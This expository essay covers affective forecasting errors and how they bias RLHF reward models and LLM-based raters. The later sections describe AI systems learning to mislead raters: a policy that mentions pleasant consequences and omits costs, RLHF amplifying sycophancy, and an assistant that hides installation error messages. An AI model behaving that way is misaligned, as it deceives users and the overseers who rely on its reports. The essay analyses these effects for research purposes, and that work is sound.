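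Gilbert and colleagues suggested that people recover from bad events partly by reinterpreting them, as when a rejected applicant decides that the job was dull anyway. People do this largely without noticing, so they leave it out of their forecasts. The researchers called this failure immune neglect, by analogy with the body's defences against disease. In one of their studies, voters who had opposed George W. Bush's campaign for governor had not expected to change their minds about him, but they thought better of him a month after he won, before he had taken office.

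To isolate the cause, the researchers needed bad events that differed in how easily people could explain them away. If people foresee their own rationalising, they should expect to recover faster from an event that is easier to explain away.

In one experiment, women at the University of Texas applied for a job that paid $25. They answered interview questions through a microphone and then received a rejection letter. Half believed that a single business student had rejected them after asking questions of doubtful relevance. The other half believed that three business students had heard relevant answers and had each independently decided to reject them. The table gives the change in happiness on a ten-point scale for the 39 women who made forecasts.

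| Time and type of rejection | Predicted change | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately, one judge | −2.10 | −0.40 |
| Immediately, three judges | −2.11 | −0.68 |
| Ten minutes later, one judge | −1.90 | 0.00 |
| Ten minutes later, three judges | −2.00 | −1.26 |

The women expected rejection by one judge to hurt as much as rejection by three. Ten minutes afterwards, those rejected by one judge were back to normal, while those rejected by three were still unhappy. The forecast error was 1.90 points for rejection by one judge and 0.74 for rejection by three.

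Focalism is an unlikely explanation, since little else happened in those ten minutes and the women knew exactly what the rejection involved. Immune neglect probably explains the difference between the two groups better than it explains the total error, because the forecasts were already about 1.5 points too negative at the moment of rejection, before anyone had much time to rationalise.

Two more experiments in *Immune neglect* followed the same plan but had weaker designs. In one, students received an unflattering personality assessment from either a computer or two experienced clinicians. Students with high self-esteem felt better five minutes later when the assessment came from the computer, and students making forecasts did not predict this difference. But two of the four groups used for this result had only five people each.

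In the other experiment, women read about a baby who suffocated in a playpen. Those who could blame the parents and babysitter were less upset than those who could not, although forecasters expected the two stories to be about equally distressing. However, in the version with careless adults, the baby also had severe brain damage and only two or three years to live, which might have changed readers' reactions for reasons unrelated to blame.

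Immune neglect predicts that people will overestimate bad feelings most when the event will be easy to explain away later. It can even lead them to misjudge which of two events will be worse. Wilson and Gilbert note that people expect an insult from a close friend to feel worse than one from a stranger, but they have more reason to come to terms with the friend's insult and may get over it sooner.

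People show a similar imbalance when they consider gambles. Wilson and Gilbert describe a study in which most people refused an even chance of winning $5 or losing $3. People predicted that losing would affect them more than winning, but losing caused no more unhappiness than winning caused happiness. Someone who compares a cautious plan with a riskier one may therefore undervalue the riskier plan by exaggerating how bad its failure would feel.

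People also explain good events to themselves, which makes the pleasure fade. In another experiment that Wilson and Gilbert describe, researchers handed students in a library a card with a dollar coin attached. Five minutes later, students were in a better mood if the card made the gift hard to explain. People who only imagined receiving the card expected to be happier with one that explained the gift clearly, so they would have chosen the less enjoyable version.

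### Choices that people can undo

People have more reason to make the best of an outcome when they are stuck with it. If they do not foresee this, we would expect them to undervalue decisions they cannot reverse. Gilbert and Ebert tested this prediction in *Decisions and Revisions* (2002) by running a short photography course at Harvard.

Each student printed two photographs and had to give one up. The researchers told some students that they could swap the prints during the next few days, and others that the choice was final. Students whose choice was final came to like the print they kept more, relative to the one they gave up, than students who could still swap. Only one student asked for a swap. The difference seemed to persist after the swapping deadline, although the evidence for it was weaker by then. Other students, whom the researchers asked for forecasts, expected the chance to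 swap to make no difference.

The researchers ran a second experiment, with 60 students and a set of art posters, which ruled out the possibility that students with a final choice had chosen more carefully. Each student ranked nine posters and then chose between copies of the ones they had ranked third and fourth. The researcher waited until they had chosen to mention whether they could exchange the poster within the next month. Fifteen minutes later, only the students who had to keep their poster had moved it up their ranking. Forecasters again expected no difference between the groups.

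The researchers then described both versions of the poster study to 89 other students and asked which they would rather join. About 66% chose the version that allowed exchanges, which had left people less satisfied.

In this case, people could choose badly without overestimating their feelings. The forecasters expected two options to feel the same and missed a benefit that only one of them had, and most people preferred the option without it. Someone who judges advice before acting on it could make the same mistake by favouring an answer that keeps her options open over one that tells her to commit.

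However, the experiments involved small stakes and short delays. Gilbert and Ebert accept that the freedom to change one's mind is valuable when a bad mistake is likely, as when choosing a job or spouse with little information. Some people also enjoy having the option.

### Unusual memories

People can misjudge how an event will feel even when they have been through it before, because the occasions they remember best are often the least typical. In *The least likely of times*, Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson (2005) asked some people to recall any instance of an event and others to recall an unusual one. Across three studies, both groups recalled equally unusual examples.

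Only the people who had recalled "any" instance made extreme forecasts. The others recalled the same sort of memory but knew that it was unusual, and seem to have allowed for this. The error therefore comes from treating an extreme case as a normal one. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives the researchers' example of someone who dreads the dentist because of one bad visit. The researchers suggest that deliberately recalling an extreme case may help, because it reminds people how unrepresentative the case is.

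Relying on a memorable occasion can push a forecast in either direction, depending on whether the occasion was wonderful or awful. This should matter most for events that vary a lot, such as holidays, and least for those that are much the same each time. People are therefore likely to misjudge two options by different amounts. A car buyer whose old car once broke down on a motorway at night may exaggerate the misery of keeping it, even if it has started every morning since.

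Experience does not reliably correct these mistakes. Gilbert and colleagues point out in *Immune neglect* that people seldom make forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong, and often forget what they predicted. When they notice an error, they may blame the particular event and learn nothing general about themselves. Deliberate practice can help. People with claustrophobia tend to overestimate how frightened they will be in a small space, but their forecasts improved within a few attempts when researchers had them predict their fear and then experience it.

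### Projecting the present onto the future

People's tastes depend on their current state. A hungry person wants food more than a full one does, and someone used to an old car is more impressed by a new one. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people know their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. They call this projection bias, and describe it with a formula:

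$$\tilde{u}(c, s' \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,u(c, s') + \alpha\,u(c, s).$$

Here $u(c, s')$ is how much a person will actually value something, $c$, in her future state $s'$. The term $u(c, s)$ is how much she would value it in her present state $s$, and $\tilde{u}$ is her forecast. The number $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the forecast is correct, and at 1 she assumes that her tastes will not change at all. Subtracting the true future value from the forecast gives the error:

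$$\tilde{u}(c, s' \mid s) - u(c, s') = \alpha\,\big[u(c, s) - u(c, s')\big].$$

So the direction of the error depends on whether a person values the thing more now or later. Suppose ice cream is worth 2 now to the shopper who has just eaten, and will be worth 8 on Thursday, when she is hungry. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, she predicts 5, an underestimate of 3. A hungry shopper buying for an evening when she will be full makes the opposite mistake. Ice cream is worth 8 to her now and will be worth 2 then, so she also predicts 5, an overestimate of 3.

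The car buyer is more like the hungry shopper. She compares the new car with her old one today, but in six months she will be used to the new one. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that people overvalue goods whose appeal depends on such comparisons, and that this can lead to misguided purchases.

The formula gives the size of the error but does not identify the mental process behind it. It would also fit a person who fails to foresee how she will come to terms with a loss. And it treats $\alpha$ as fixed, although someone may be better at anticipating hunger than boredom with a car.

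Projection bias distorts a comparison between two options unless the person's change of state will alter the value of both by the same amount. Suppose someone furious with her manager asks an AI assistant for advice. One answer helps her write a resignation letter, and the other suggests waiting a week. While she is angry, sending the letter is worth 8 to her, but in a week it will be worth 2. Waiting is worth 4 either way. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, she predicts that the letter will be worth 5 and prefers it to waiting, but a week later she would value having sent it half as much as having waited.

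## When does a forecasting error change what a reward model learns?

A reward model trained on the angry employee's choice would learn the wrong order, but one trained on the choice of a car buyer who overrates two cars equally would still learn the right order. A little algebra shows when a forecasting error changes the order learned.

### From forecasts to scores

Let $u(y)$ be the feeling that response $y$ will actually lead to, added up over time, and let $f(y)$ be the rater's forecast of it. Assume that she compares responses only by these forecasts, and that her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model:

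$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(k\,[f(y_1)-f(y_2)]\big).$$

The slope $k$ sets how strongly one unit of forecast feeling sways her choice. With enough comparisons, a flexible reward model will match these probabilities, so the difference between its two scores will be $k\,[f(y_1)-f(y_2)]$. The model has learned forecast feeling, up to a scale and a constant. Writing $e(y) = f(y) - u(y)$ for the forecasting error gives

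$$r(y_1)-r(y_2) = k\,[u(y_1)-u(y_2)] + k\,[e(y_1)-e(y_2)].$$

The first term is what the developer wants the model to learn. The second is zero if the rater misjudges both responses by the same amount. It reverses the order of the two responses if it has the opposite sign to the first term and is larger in magnitude. A small error about one of two close options can therefore make the model rank them wrongly, even though a huge error shared by every response is harmless here.

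Raters also make forecasts when they judge unfinished work. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that a rater judging part of a chain of reasoning imagines how it will continue. She can prefer or reject the same fragment depending on whether she expects it to end well. They propose interpreting her preference as a judgement of how far a step falls short of the best available one, but this does not make her forecast more accurate.

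### A short lift and a long one

Suppose someone who feels low asks an assistant what to do at the weekend. Answer A suggests a day at a theme park, which would lift her mood by 8 points, with the lift halving every day. Answer B suggests joining a choir, which would lift her mood by only 3 points, but that lift would take 10 days to halve. A lift that starts at $h$ and has a half-life of $T$ days adds up to

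$$\int_0^\infty h\,2^{-t/T}\,dt = \frac{hT}{\ln 2}.$$

The total is 11.5 for A and 43.3 for B, so the choir does her almost four times as much good. The table shows how often she would choose A if $k$ is 0.05.

| Her forecast | Total for A | Total for B | Chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for both | 11.5 | 43.3 | 17% |
| Double the true total for both | 23.1 | 86.6 | 4% |
| Correct lifts, but a 10-day half-life for both | 115.4 | 43.3 | 97% |

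In the second row, she exaggerates both options but still ranks them correctly. In the third, she is right about the choir and about how good the theme park will feel on the day. She misjudges only how long that feeling will last, but that mistake is enough to teach the reward model that A is better.

An error smaller than a factor of ten is enough to put A ahead of B, since she only has to expect A's lift to have a half-life of more than 3.75 days. Making the same error about both options can also reverse the order. If she adds 4.4 days to each half-life, the totals are equal, and any larger addition puts A ahead, because an extra day of half-life adds more to the total of the option with the bigger lift.

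The numbers are invented, but the rejected job applicants made the same kind of mistake when they expected to recover as slowly from rejection by one judge as from rejection by three.

### When every forecast is too high by the same factor

Doubling both totals keeps the order but cuts A's share from 17% to 4%. The labels are more one-sided, so the reward model learns a bigger gap between the two options. This assumes the random variation in her choices stays the same size. If her choices vary because her forecasts do, doubling the forecasts also doubles the variation, and A's share stays at 17%.

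The bigger gap matters when developers weigh the reward against something the forecasting error doesn't inflate, such as the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy that best balances the two multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Doubling every score therefore has the same effect as halving $\beta$. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the trained policy gives B 83% of the time after correct forecasts and 96% of the time after doubled ones. Developers who set $\beta$ by trial and error may compensate for this without knowing it.

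Developers are less likely to compensate for doubled forecasts if the reward has a second part. Suppose they add 2 points to A for some merit that B lacks, such as being free. With correct forecasts, B leads by 1.59 points on feeling, so A wins overall. With doubled forecasts, B leads by 3.17 points on feeling and wins overall. A rater can make the same mistake when she weighs pleasure against price. If she expects each car to give her twice the pleasure it will, but judges its price correctly, she may rank the cars correctly by pleasure and still buy one that is not worth the money.

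A rater's ranking of options can also change if she overestimates bad feelings more than good ones. A plan with an even chance of +10 or −8 is worth +1 on average, but if she doubles only the bad outcome, she forecasts −3 and prefers to do nothing. Labels like hers could make a policy too cautious about risky advice.

### Raters who exaggerate more than others

Developers pool labels from many raters, and the pooling method affects how much influence the worst exaggerators have. Suppose six of ten raters would get 10 units more feeling from B than from A and forecast this correctly. The other four would get 10 units more from A but forecast 40.

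If all ten always choose the option with the higher forecast, B wins 60% of comparisons, whether or not the four exaggerate. If the developers average numerical ratings instead, the exaggeration puts A ahead by 10 units, whereas accurate ratings would have put B ahead by 2. Exaggeration has an intermediate effect if choices follow a Bradley–Terry model. With a slope of 0.05, B wins 52% of comparisons if everyone forecasts correctly, but only 42% if the four exaggerate, because exaggerating makes them choose A more consistently. B's share stays above 37% however much they exaggerate.

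*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) derives the general rule for what a reward model learns when there is "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity. A Bradley–Terry fit then ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the other responses. Fitting a model to numerical ratings by least squares recovers the average rating instead. The theorem assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs, and a model that can give any response any score.

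The Borda count limits the influence of someone who exaggerates how much an option will matter to her, but also of someone who correctly expects it to matter a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a range of possible scores for each response. This can reveal disagreement among raters, but not an error they all share.

Another approach is to estimate how each person uses the rating scale. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) does this for 1,394 people in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of AI responses. It estimates an offset for how high or low each person generally rates, and a slope for how widely their ratings spread. Because each estimate is based on few ratings, the method pulls uncertain estimates towards the average.

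This reduced the error in predicting people's other ratings by 8.6%, compared with using one slope for everyone. The share of pairs in the right order stayed at 68.3%, because stretching a scale cannot reorder the items on it. But the Bradley–Terry loss on new pairs fell by 5.7%, and most of that improvement came from a minority of unusual raters. Training algorithms use the size of the gap between scores as well as the order, so the correction could still change what a policy learns.

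Other researchers build similar corrections into the Bradley–Terry model. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) gives each expert who judged its mental-health questions a separate offset and slope. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) gives each annotator a commitment score, where 0 means choosing at random. An annotator who exaggerates every difference would choose more consistently, and so could look more committed. All these methods compare raters with one another, so they cannot detect that the average rater expects too much.

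### Features that a response mentions

Focalism produces an uneven error that a policy can exploit. Suppose that following a response has consequences $x_1, x_2, \dots$, and that consequence $j$ adds $w_j x_j$ to the total feeling. Let $m_j(y)$ be 1 if the response mentions that consequence and 0 if it does not. If mentioning a consequence multiplies its weight by $1+\phi$, the rater's forecast is

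$$f(y) = \sum_j \big(1+\phi\, m_j(y)\big)\, w_j x_j = u(y) + \phi \sum_j m_j(y)\, w_j x_j.$$

The last sum is the error. It depends on what the response mentions, so an assistant can change the error without changing what happens to the user.

Suppose a new car's quiet ride is worth 4 to the buyer and the loan repayments are worth −6, so buying would leave her 2 points worse off than keeping her old car. She knows about both, but she gives double weight to anything the answer mentions ($\phi = 1$).

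| An answer that recommends buying and mentions | Her forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither | −2 |
| Both | −4 |
| Only the repayments | −8 |
| Only the quiet ride | +2 |

Only the last answer scores higher than keeping the old car, which scores 0. Everything in that answer is true, and the buyer has not forgotten the loan. A reward model fitted to such choices rewards mentions of pleasant consequences and penalizes mentions of unpleasant ones. During reinforcement learning, the policy can raise its score by changing its wording without improving its advice, so it learns to describe the ride and leave out the loan.

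If an answer mentioned every consequence, the buyer would overestimate them all equally and still make the right choice. But no answer can describe everything in a person's ordinary week, so the buyer overestimates the consequences it mentions relative to those it leaves out.

This is a prediction from the formula, not an experimental result. Reward models do appear to give too much weight to what is visible in a text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that several superficial features of responses had an average correlation of 0.36 with the preferences of trained models, but −0.12 with those of people. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight bias towards longer answers in the preference data. It also argues that correcting one such bias can shift optimisation towards another. A developer who penalised cheerful detail might therefore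 end up with a model that produces vague optimism instead.

### More labels and more optimisation

Collecting more labels reduces random error but not an error that all the raters make. If every rater thinks the theme park will have a 10-day half-life, A's share will typically be within about 2 percentage points of 97% after 100 comparisons, and within about 0.2 points after 10,000. The correct figure is 17%, so the extra labels only make the developer more certain of the wrong figure.

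Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel, as the medical students' errors about Match Day did, so pooling ratings from many people should help, but only if the errors cancel for each kind of response. If raters overrate exciting advice and underrate dull advice, averaging their ratings preserves both errors.

A bias can also survive if only some raters have it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose judgement shifts under stress. They offer this as a hypothesis and have not measured it in a real system, but their arithmetic applies to any shared bias. If a bias affects 20% of the labels and makes a certain kind of response 15 percentage points more likely to win in those labels, that response's overall chance of winning rises from 50% to 53%. The reward model then learns to score it 0.12 points higher than the alternative.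 Hiring more raters does not help if the same proportion have the bias.

Raters who work under the same conditions provide less information than their number suggests. If their ratings have a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the bias harder to measure but not larger.

Training can amplify even a lead of 0.12. It multiplies the odds of the favoured response by $e^{0.12/\beta}$, which is 3.3 if $\beta$ is 0.1. A response that the starting model gave 20% of the time would then appear 45% of the time. The theme park error is much bigger. If $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model suggests A 20% of the time, the trained policy suggests it 90% of the time. With correct forecasts, training would have cut that to 5%.

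Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general formula for this effect. Let $g$ be 1 if a response shows some behaviour and 0 otherwise. The rate of the behaviour changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

Optimisation therefore increases a behaviour if it is more common among the starting model's high-scoring responses than among its low-scoring ones. If the starting model always or never behaves that way, optimisation doesn't change the behaviour. The formula assumes that training finds the best possible balance between reward and penalty, but in practice training is less exact.

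The researchers tested the idea on agreement with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others.

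This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it does not measure affective forecasting errors. A rater might favour agreement because it is pleasant to read or because she shares the user's mistake, without predicting how anyone will feel later.

The analysis also gives a reason not to rely on average errors. When the drift penalty is strong, the average difference in reward between two kinds of response determines which becomes more common. When the penalty is weak, a few responses with extremely high scores can outweigh the average. By the same logic, a few suggestions that raters greatly overrate could do more damage than we would expect from the modest average errors in psychological studies.

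### False beliefs about the outcome

So far the rater has known what will happen and misjudged only how it will feel. Often she is unsure of both. Suppose she sees information $o$ and gives each outcome $s$ a probability $B(s \mid o)$. If she expects outcome $s$ to be worth $v(s)$ to her, her forecast is

$$f(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, v(s).$$

An error in $B$ is outcome misprediction, and an error in $v$ is an affective forecasting error. The label depends only on the sum, so different mistakes can produce the same label. Suppose a car has an even chance of fitting in the garage, and is worth 10 to the buyer if it fits and −10 if it doesn't, so its true value is 0. If she thinks it has a 90% chance of fitting, she forecasts 8. She would also forecast 8 if she knew the odds but thought a car that fitted would be worth 26.

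*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies errors in $B$. Its rater sees only part of what an AI system does, but correctly values each outcome she considers possible. The paper proves that RLHF then favours the policy whose results look best to her, even with unlimited comparisons. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations and that her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

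In one example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages if an installation fails. A rater who sees a log without errors may think that nothing went wrong, so the assistant learns to hide them. If the rater is suspicious and takes a missing message to mean that the assistant skipped a step, the assistant learns to produce long logs that she does not want to read. Lang and colleagues proved that if RLHF leads to a worse policy than the best one, that policy must make the rater overestimate its results more than the best policy would, give up some real value to stop her underestimating them, or both.

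They then considered a developer who knows the rater's beliefs exactly. Ordinary RLHF found the wrong policy in four simple tests, and taking her beliefs into account led to the best policy in three of them. In the fourth, the comparisons did not contain enough information. If a clean installation and one with hidden errors look identical to her, her choices reveal only the average value she puts on the two, and no amount of data can separate them. When the comparisons do contain enough information, small mistakes about her beliefs cause only small mistakes in the reward.

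Their analysis leaves out what an assistant tells the rater about its own results, which could change her beliefs directly. The analysis also treats her values as correct. A developer could know everything she believes about the theme park's rides and queues and still not know that she overestimates how long the pleasure will last.

### Working back from choices to feelings

People's choices alone don't give developers enough information to identify a forecasting error and subtract it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. An observer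 can therefore explain everything she does while being completely wrong about what she wants.

Simplicity is not a reliable way to choose an explanation, because some of the simplest are absurd. One is that she wants nothing and just happens to act as she does. Another is that she is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does at every moment. A third is that she wants the opposite and gets every decision wrong. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart that is about equally simple, in which both her wants and her planning are reversed.

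The proof assumes the observer has perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour and surroundings, so more data would not help. It measures simplicity by the length of a computer program and assumes a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of a person would be more complicated than the absurd ones, but they do not prove this.

In the weekend example, one rater chooses A 97% of the time because a day at a theme park really does cheer her up for weeks. Another chooses it equally often because she wrongly expects it to, so their labels are identical. A developer could tell them apart by asking how they feel a week later, but would still have to decide that the later feeling is the one that counts. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of decision a normative assumption, and the developer cannot infer it from behaviour.

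The prospects are better when a system starts from a roughly correct model of the person. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how errors in such a model affect the reward that a system infers from people's actions. In the worst case, a tiny error can make the inferred reward almost as wrong as possible. But their example puts the error at exactly the actions the system observes, which is unlikely to occur naturally.

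Under milder conditions, they proved that the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. This requires the data to identify a single best reward. It also requires "log-concavity", which roughly means that increasing the reward for something never makes a person less likely to choose it. The researchers found the same pattern in simulations of short-sighted people and of people with false beliefs about how the world works. They also found it in recordings of 10 people playing a spacecraft-landing game, where the inferred reward was more accurate when the assumed model was closer to how these people played.

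For the theme park, an approximate correction could therefore be good enough. Suppose developers think that raters overestimate its half-life tenfold, but the true factor is eight. They would correct the forecast of 115.4 to 11.5, when it should be 14.4, and B would still win easily. However, they would have to get the factor from somewhere other than the comparisons. They would also need the forecast itself, but the comparisons give only the difference between two forecasts, multiplied by an unknown slope.

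In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and found that ignoring a bias reduced a system's accuracy far more than the bias itself did. They compared a system that knew the bias with one that assumed people were rational apart from random mistakes. In one case, a short-sighted person walked towards a small reward nearby because she could not see a larger one further away. The system that assumed she could see both rewards concluded that the distant one was not much better.

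A less demanding method is to estimate only how rational a person is. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) fitted a "rationality coefficient", which plays the same role as the slope $k$. In simulations, this helped when people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. Overestimating rationality was worse than underestimating it, because the system then treated people's mistakes as strong evidence of what they wanted. In a test with seven people, fitting the coefficient improved results on a task that was hard to demonstrate and did no harm on easy comparisons.

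A fitted slope can correct for raters who exaggerate everything by the same factor, but it cannot fix the order in the theme park example, because A ranks above B for every positive value of $k$.

The method also needs a calibration stage, in which Ghosal and colleagues told people what reward to pursue and measured how well they pursued it. This works for coloured squares on a grid, where a researcher can tell people what each square is worth. It is much harder for feelings. If a researcher told the rater that the pleasure of a theme park halves every day, the rater would no longer make the mistake the researcher was trying to measure.

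## Do language models that replace human raters make the same errors?

Developers who cannot correct raters' forecasting errors may prefer to replace the raters with a language model that compares answers or simulates a user. Whether this removes the errors depends on what the model has learned to predict.

The car buyer forecast a happiness of 9 and reported a 5 in the sixth month. A developer could give a model her profile and ask how happy she will be six months after buying the car. If the model predicts about 9, it is reproducing people's forecasts, and a reward model trained on its labels will learn their errors. If it predicts about 5, it is reproducing experienced feelings, and its labels will be more accurate than hers. It could also predict 2, which matches neither her forecast nor her experience, and its labels would then contain a different error from hers.

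### What a model can learn from text

Models learn about feelings mainly from what people write, which includes both forecasts and reports. One person writes that losing her job would destroy her, and another describes how he felt two years after losing his. A question that begins "How would you feel if..." resembles forecasts more than reports, which is a reason to expect models to answer it with forecasts.

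Honest reports could also mislead a model, because people tend to write about an event when it is on their minds. Few people post about a day when they didn't think about their divorce. A model trained on such text could learn how strongly people feel when they think about an event, which people forecast fairly well, but it would learn less about how often they think about it, which they forecast badly.

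Language models are also trained on text about affective forecasting research. A model that recognises a question about tenure or student housing from the published studies may use their findings to correct its answer, but still make the usual error when the question is about a car.

### How winning and losing would feel

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg asked ten models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Nine were chat models and one was a base model, which is trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions or suit people's preferences.

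The researchers collected ratings in three ways. They put each amount in its own prompt, presented the amounts one at a time with the model's earlier ratings in view, or listed all the amounts in a single prompt. Only GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated outcomes in all three ways. The other models rated each amount only in its own prompt.

To describe how ratings grew with the amount $x$, the researchers fitted curves of the form

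$$\text{strength of feeling} = \beta x^{\rho},$$

with separate values for gains and losses. If $\rho$ is 1, winning ten times as much feels ten times as good. A standard estimate from people's choices is 0.88, which makes it feel 7.6 times as good. In isolation, the chat models had exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. At 0.2, a £10 win feels only 1.6 times as good as a £1 win. For GPT-4o mini, whose exponent was at most 0.03, the two wins feel almost the same.

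The two models that rated outcomes in all three ways gave much more proportional ratings when they could compare outcomes. The same happened in a second task, about percentage changes in a share price.

| How the models rated outcomes | Exponent, gambling | Exponent, share prices |
|---|---|---|
| One per prompt | about 0.16 to 0.20 | 0.26 to 0.43 |
| One at a time, with earlier ratings in view | 0.34 to 0.56 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
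| All in one prompt | 0.87 to 0.98 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

Asking for a whole list of numbers might encourage even spacing. But the exponents also rose when the models rated one outcome at a time and could see their earlier ratings, so the list format is not the only cause.

The flattening would matter if a developer used isolated ratings as a reward. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.2, winning £1 scores 30 and winning nothing scores 0. Winning £10 then scores 47.5, so a 50% chance of winning £10 has an average score of 23.8. A policy trained on these scores would recommend a certain £1 over this gamble, which is worth £5 on average. If $\rho$ were 0.98, the gamble would score almost five times as much as the certain £1. Training on a simulated user's emotion could have this problem because it scores one conversation at a time.

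People doing the same task rate gains and equal losses about equally strongly, but the nine chat models rated gains more strongly when they rated each outcome in isolation. Eight did so at every amount, and the ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, did so only above about £2. Gemini 3 Flash put wins of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale and losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom. When all the gambling outcomes were in one prompt, the difference disappeared for GPT-5-nano and slightly reversed for Kimi K2.5.

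This tilt matches neither the forecasts nor the feelings in the gambling study that Wilson and Gilbert describe. People in that study expected a loss to affect them more than a win, but they reacted about equally to both.

The base model, which was not trained on human preferences, had the same tilt toward positive ratings, with a fitted rating of about 41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it, so preference training may not explain the tilt. Marks and Vollberg suggest that models may inherit the tilt from language, in which positive words are more common than negative ones. They treat the base-model result as preliminary because it comes from a single model and an earlier version of the prompts.

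The models' choices were less unusual. Most models usually took a gamble when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount. They weighted losses 0.88 to 1.59 times as heavily as gains, while people weight them about twice as heavily. The models' ratings did not reliably explain their choices better than the sums of money did. This may be another effect of comparison, since every choice puts at least two outcomes side by side. People's judgements also change when they see options together.

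The ratings show that the same model can give very different values to the same outcomes depending on the layout of the prompt. They are not predictions of a user's feelings, because the prompts addressed each model as a participant and asked how it would feel. They also concern a single moment, so they cannot reveal durability bias.

### Stronger and longer reactions

*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, with 747 people on a gambling game. The models played 90 rounds and rated their happiness every two or three rounds. The people had played a visual version of the game.

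The estimated parameter $\gamma$ describes how quickly earlier results stopped affecting the ratings. A result from three rounds ago keeps a weight of $\gamma^3$, which is about an eighth if $\gamma$ is 0.5 and about half if it is 0.8. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had values close to people's. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had higher values, so past results affected their ratings for longer than people's. The immediate effect of a result did not differ reliably between models and people.

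That combination resembles durability bias without intensity bias, but it may arise only because earlier results stay in a model's prompt while a person's mind wanders. The game also measures persistence over rounds, not weeks, and these models are now old.

In another experiment, language models generally reacted more strongly than people did. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, showed people and four models how one player had divided 30 points with another, and asked for a rating from −100 to +100. After unfair splits, the models' ratings were 19 to 48 points more negative than people's. After fair splits, three of the four models gave more positive ratings than people did.

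The people in this study rated what they felt, so the models overstated experienced feelings. But the study did not include a separate group who predicted how an unfair split would feel. Without those predictions, we can't tell whether the models were reproducing human forecasts of outrage or making an error of their own.

Liu and colleagues also found that asking for an emotion rating made both people and models more willing to pay to punish the unfair player. The effect was larger in three of the four models than in people. A developer who asks a judge model to rate a user's feelings before it chooses between two answers could therefore change its choice.

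### Simulated users and real ones

Researchers can compare a simulated user with a real one by giving both the same conversation. In distressing situations, simulated users often express too much emotion. In *VicSim*, Li, Liu and Huang (2025) trained a model to play people reporting incidents such as noise or suspicious activity to campus safety teams. When the model wrote several messages in a row, it used an average of 0.74 positive and 0.27 negative emotional words, compared with 0.35 and 0.17 for real people. Its messages were generally 57% to 76% longer, which might explain the extra negative words but probably not all the positive ones.

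Models that play medical patients similarly express emotion more often than people playing the same kind of role. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026), about 69% of the people's replies were neutral, compared with about 51% of the models' replies. The models expressed more fear, disgust and sadness.

In other settings, simulated users are too pleasant. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of simulated users' turns and 20% of real users' turns. According to *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), real customers are blunter and more emotional about failed deliveries than simulated ones. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that model-written chat was generally more positive than human chat. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations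 with LLMs* (2026), however, synthetic conversations matched real ones in emotional tone on average, but varied much less from turn to turn.

Both tendencies could arise if a simulator keeps expressing the mood its instructions imply. In one example from Li and colleagues, the instructions described a caller becoming frustrated about a noisy neighbour. When the dispatcher promised to alert officers, the real caller said thank you, but the simulated one complained about the delay. Such a prompt describes the incident but not the rest of the caller's day, so it could produce something like focalism even in a model that had not learned it from people.

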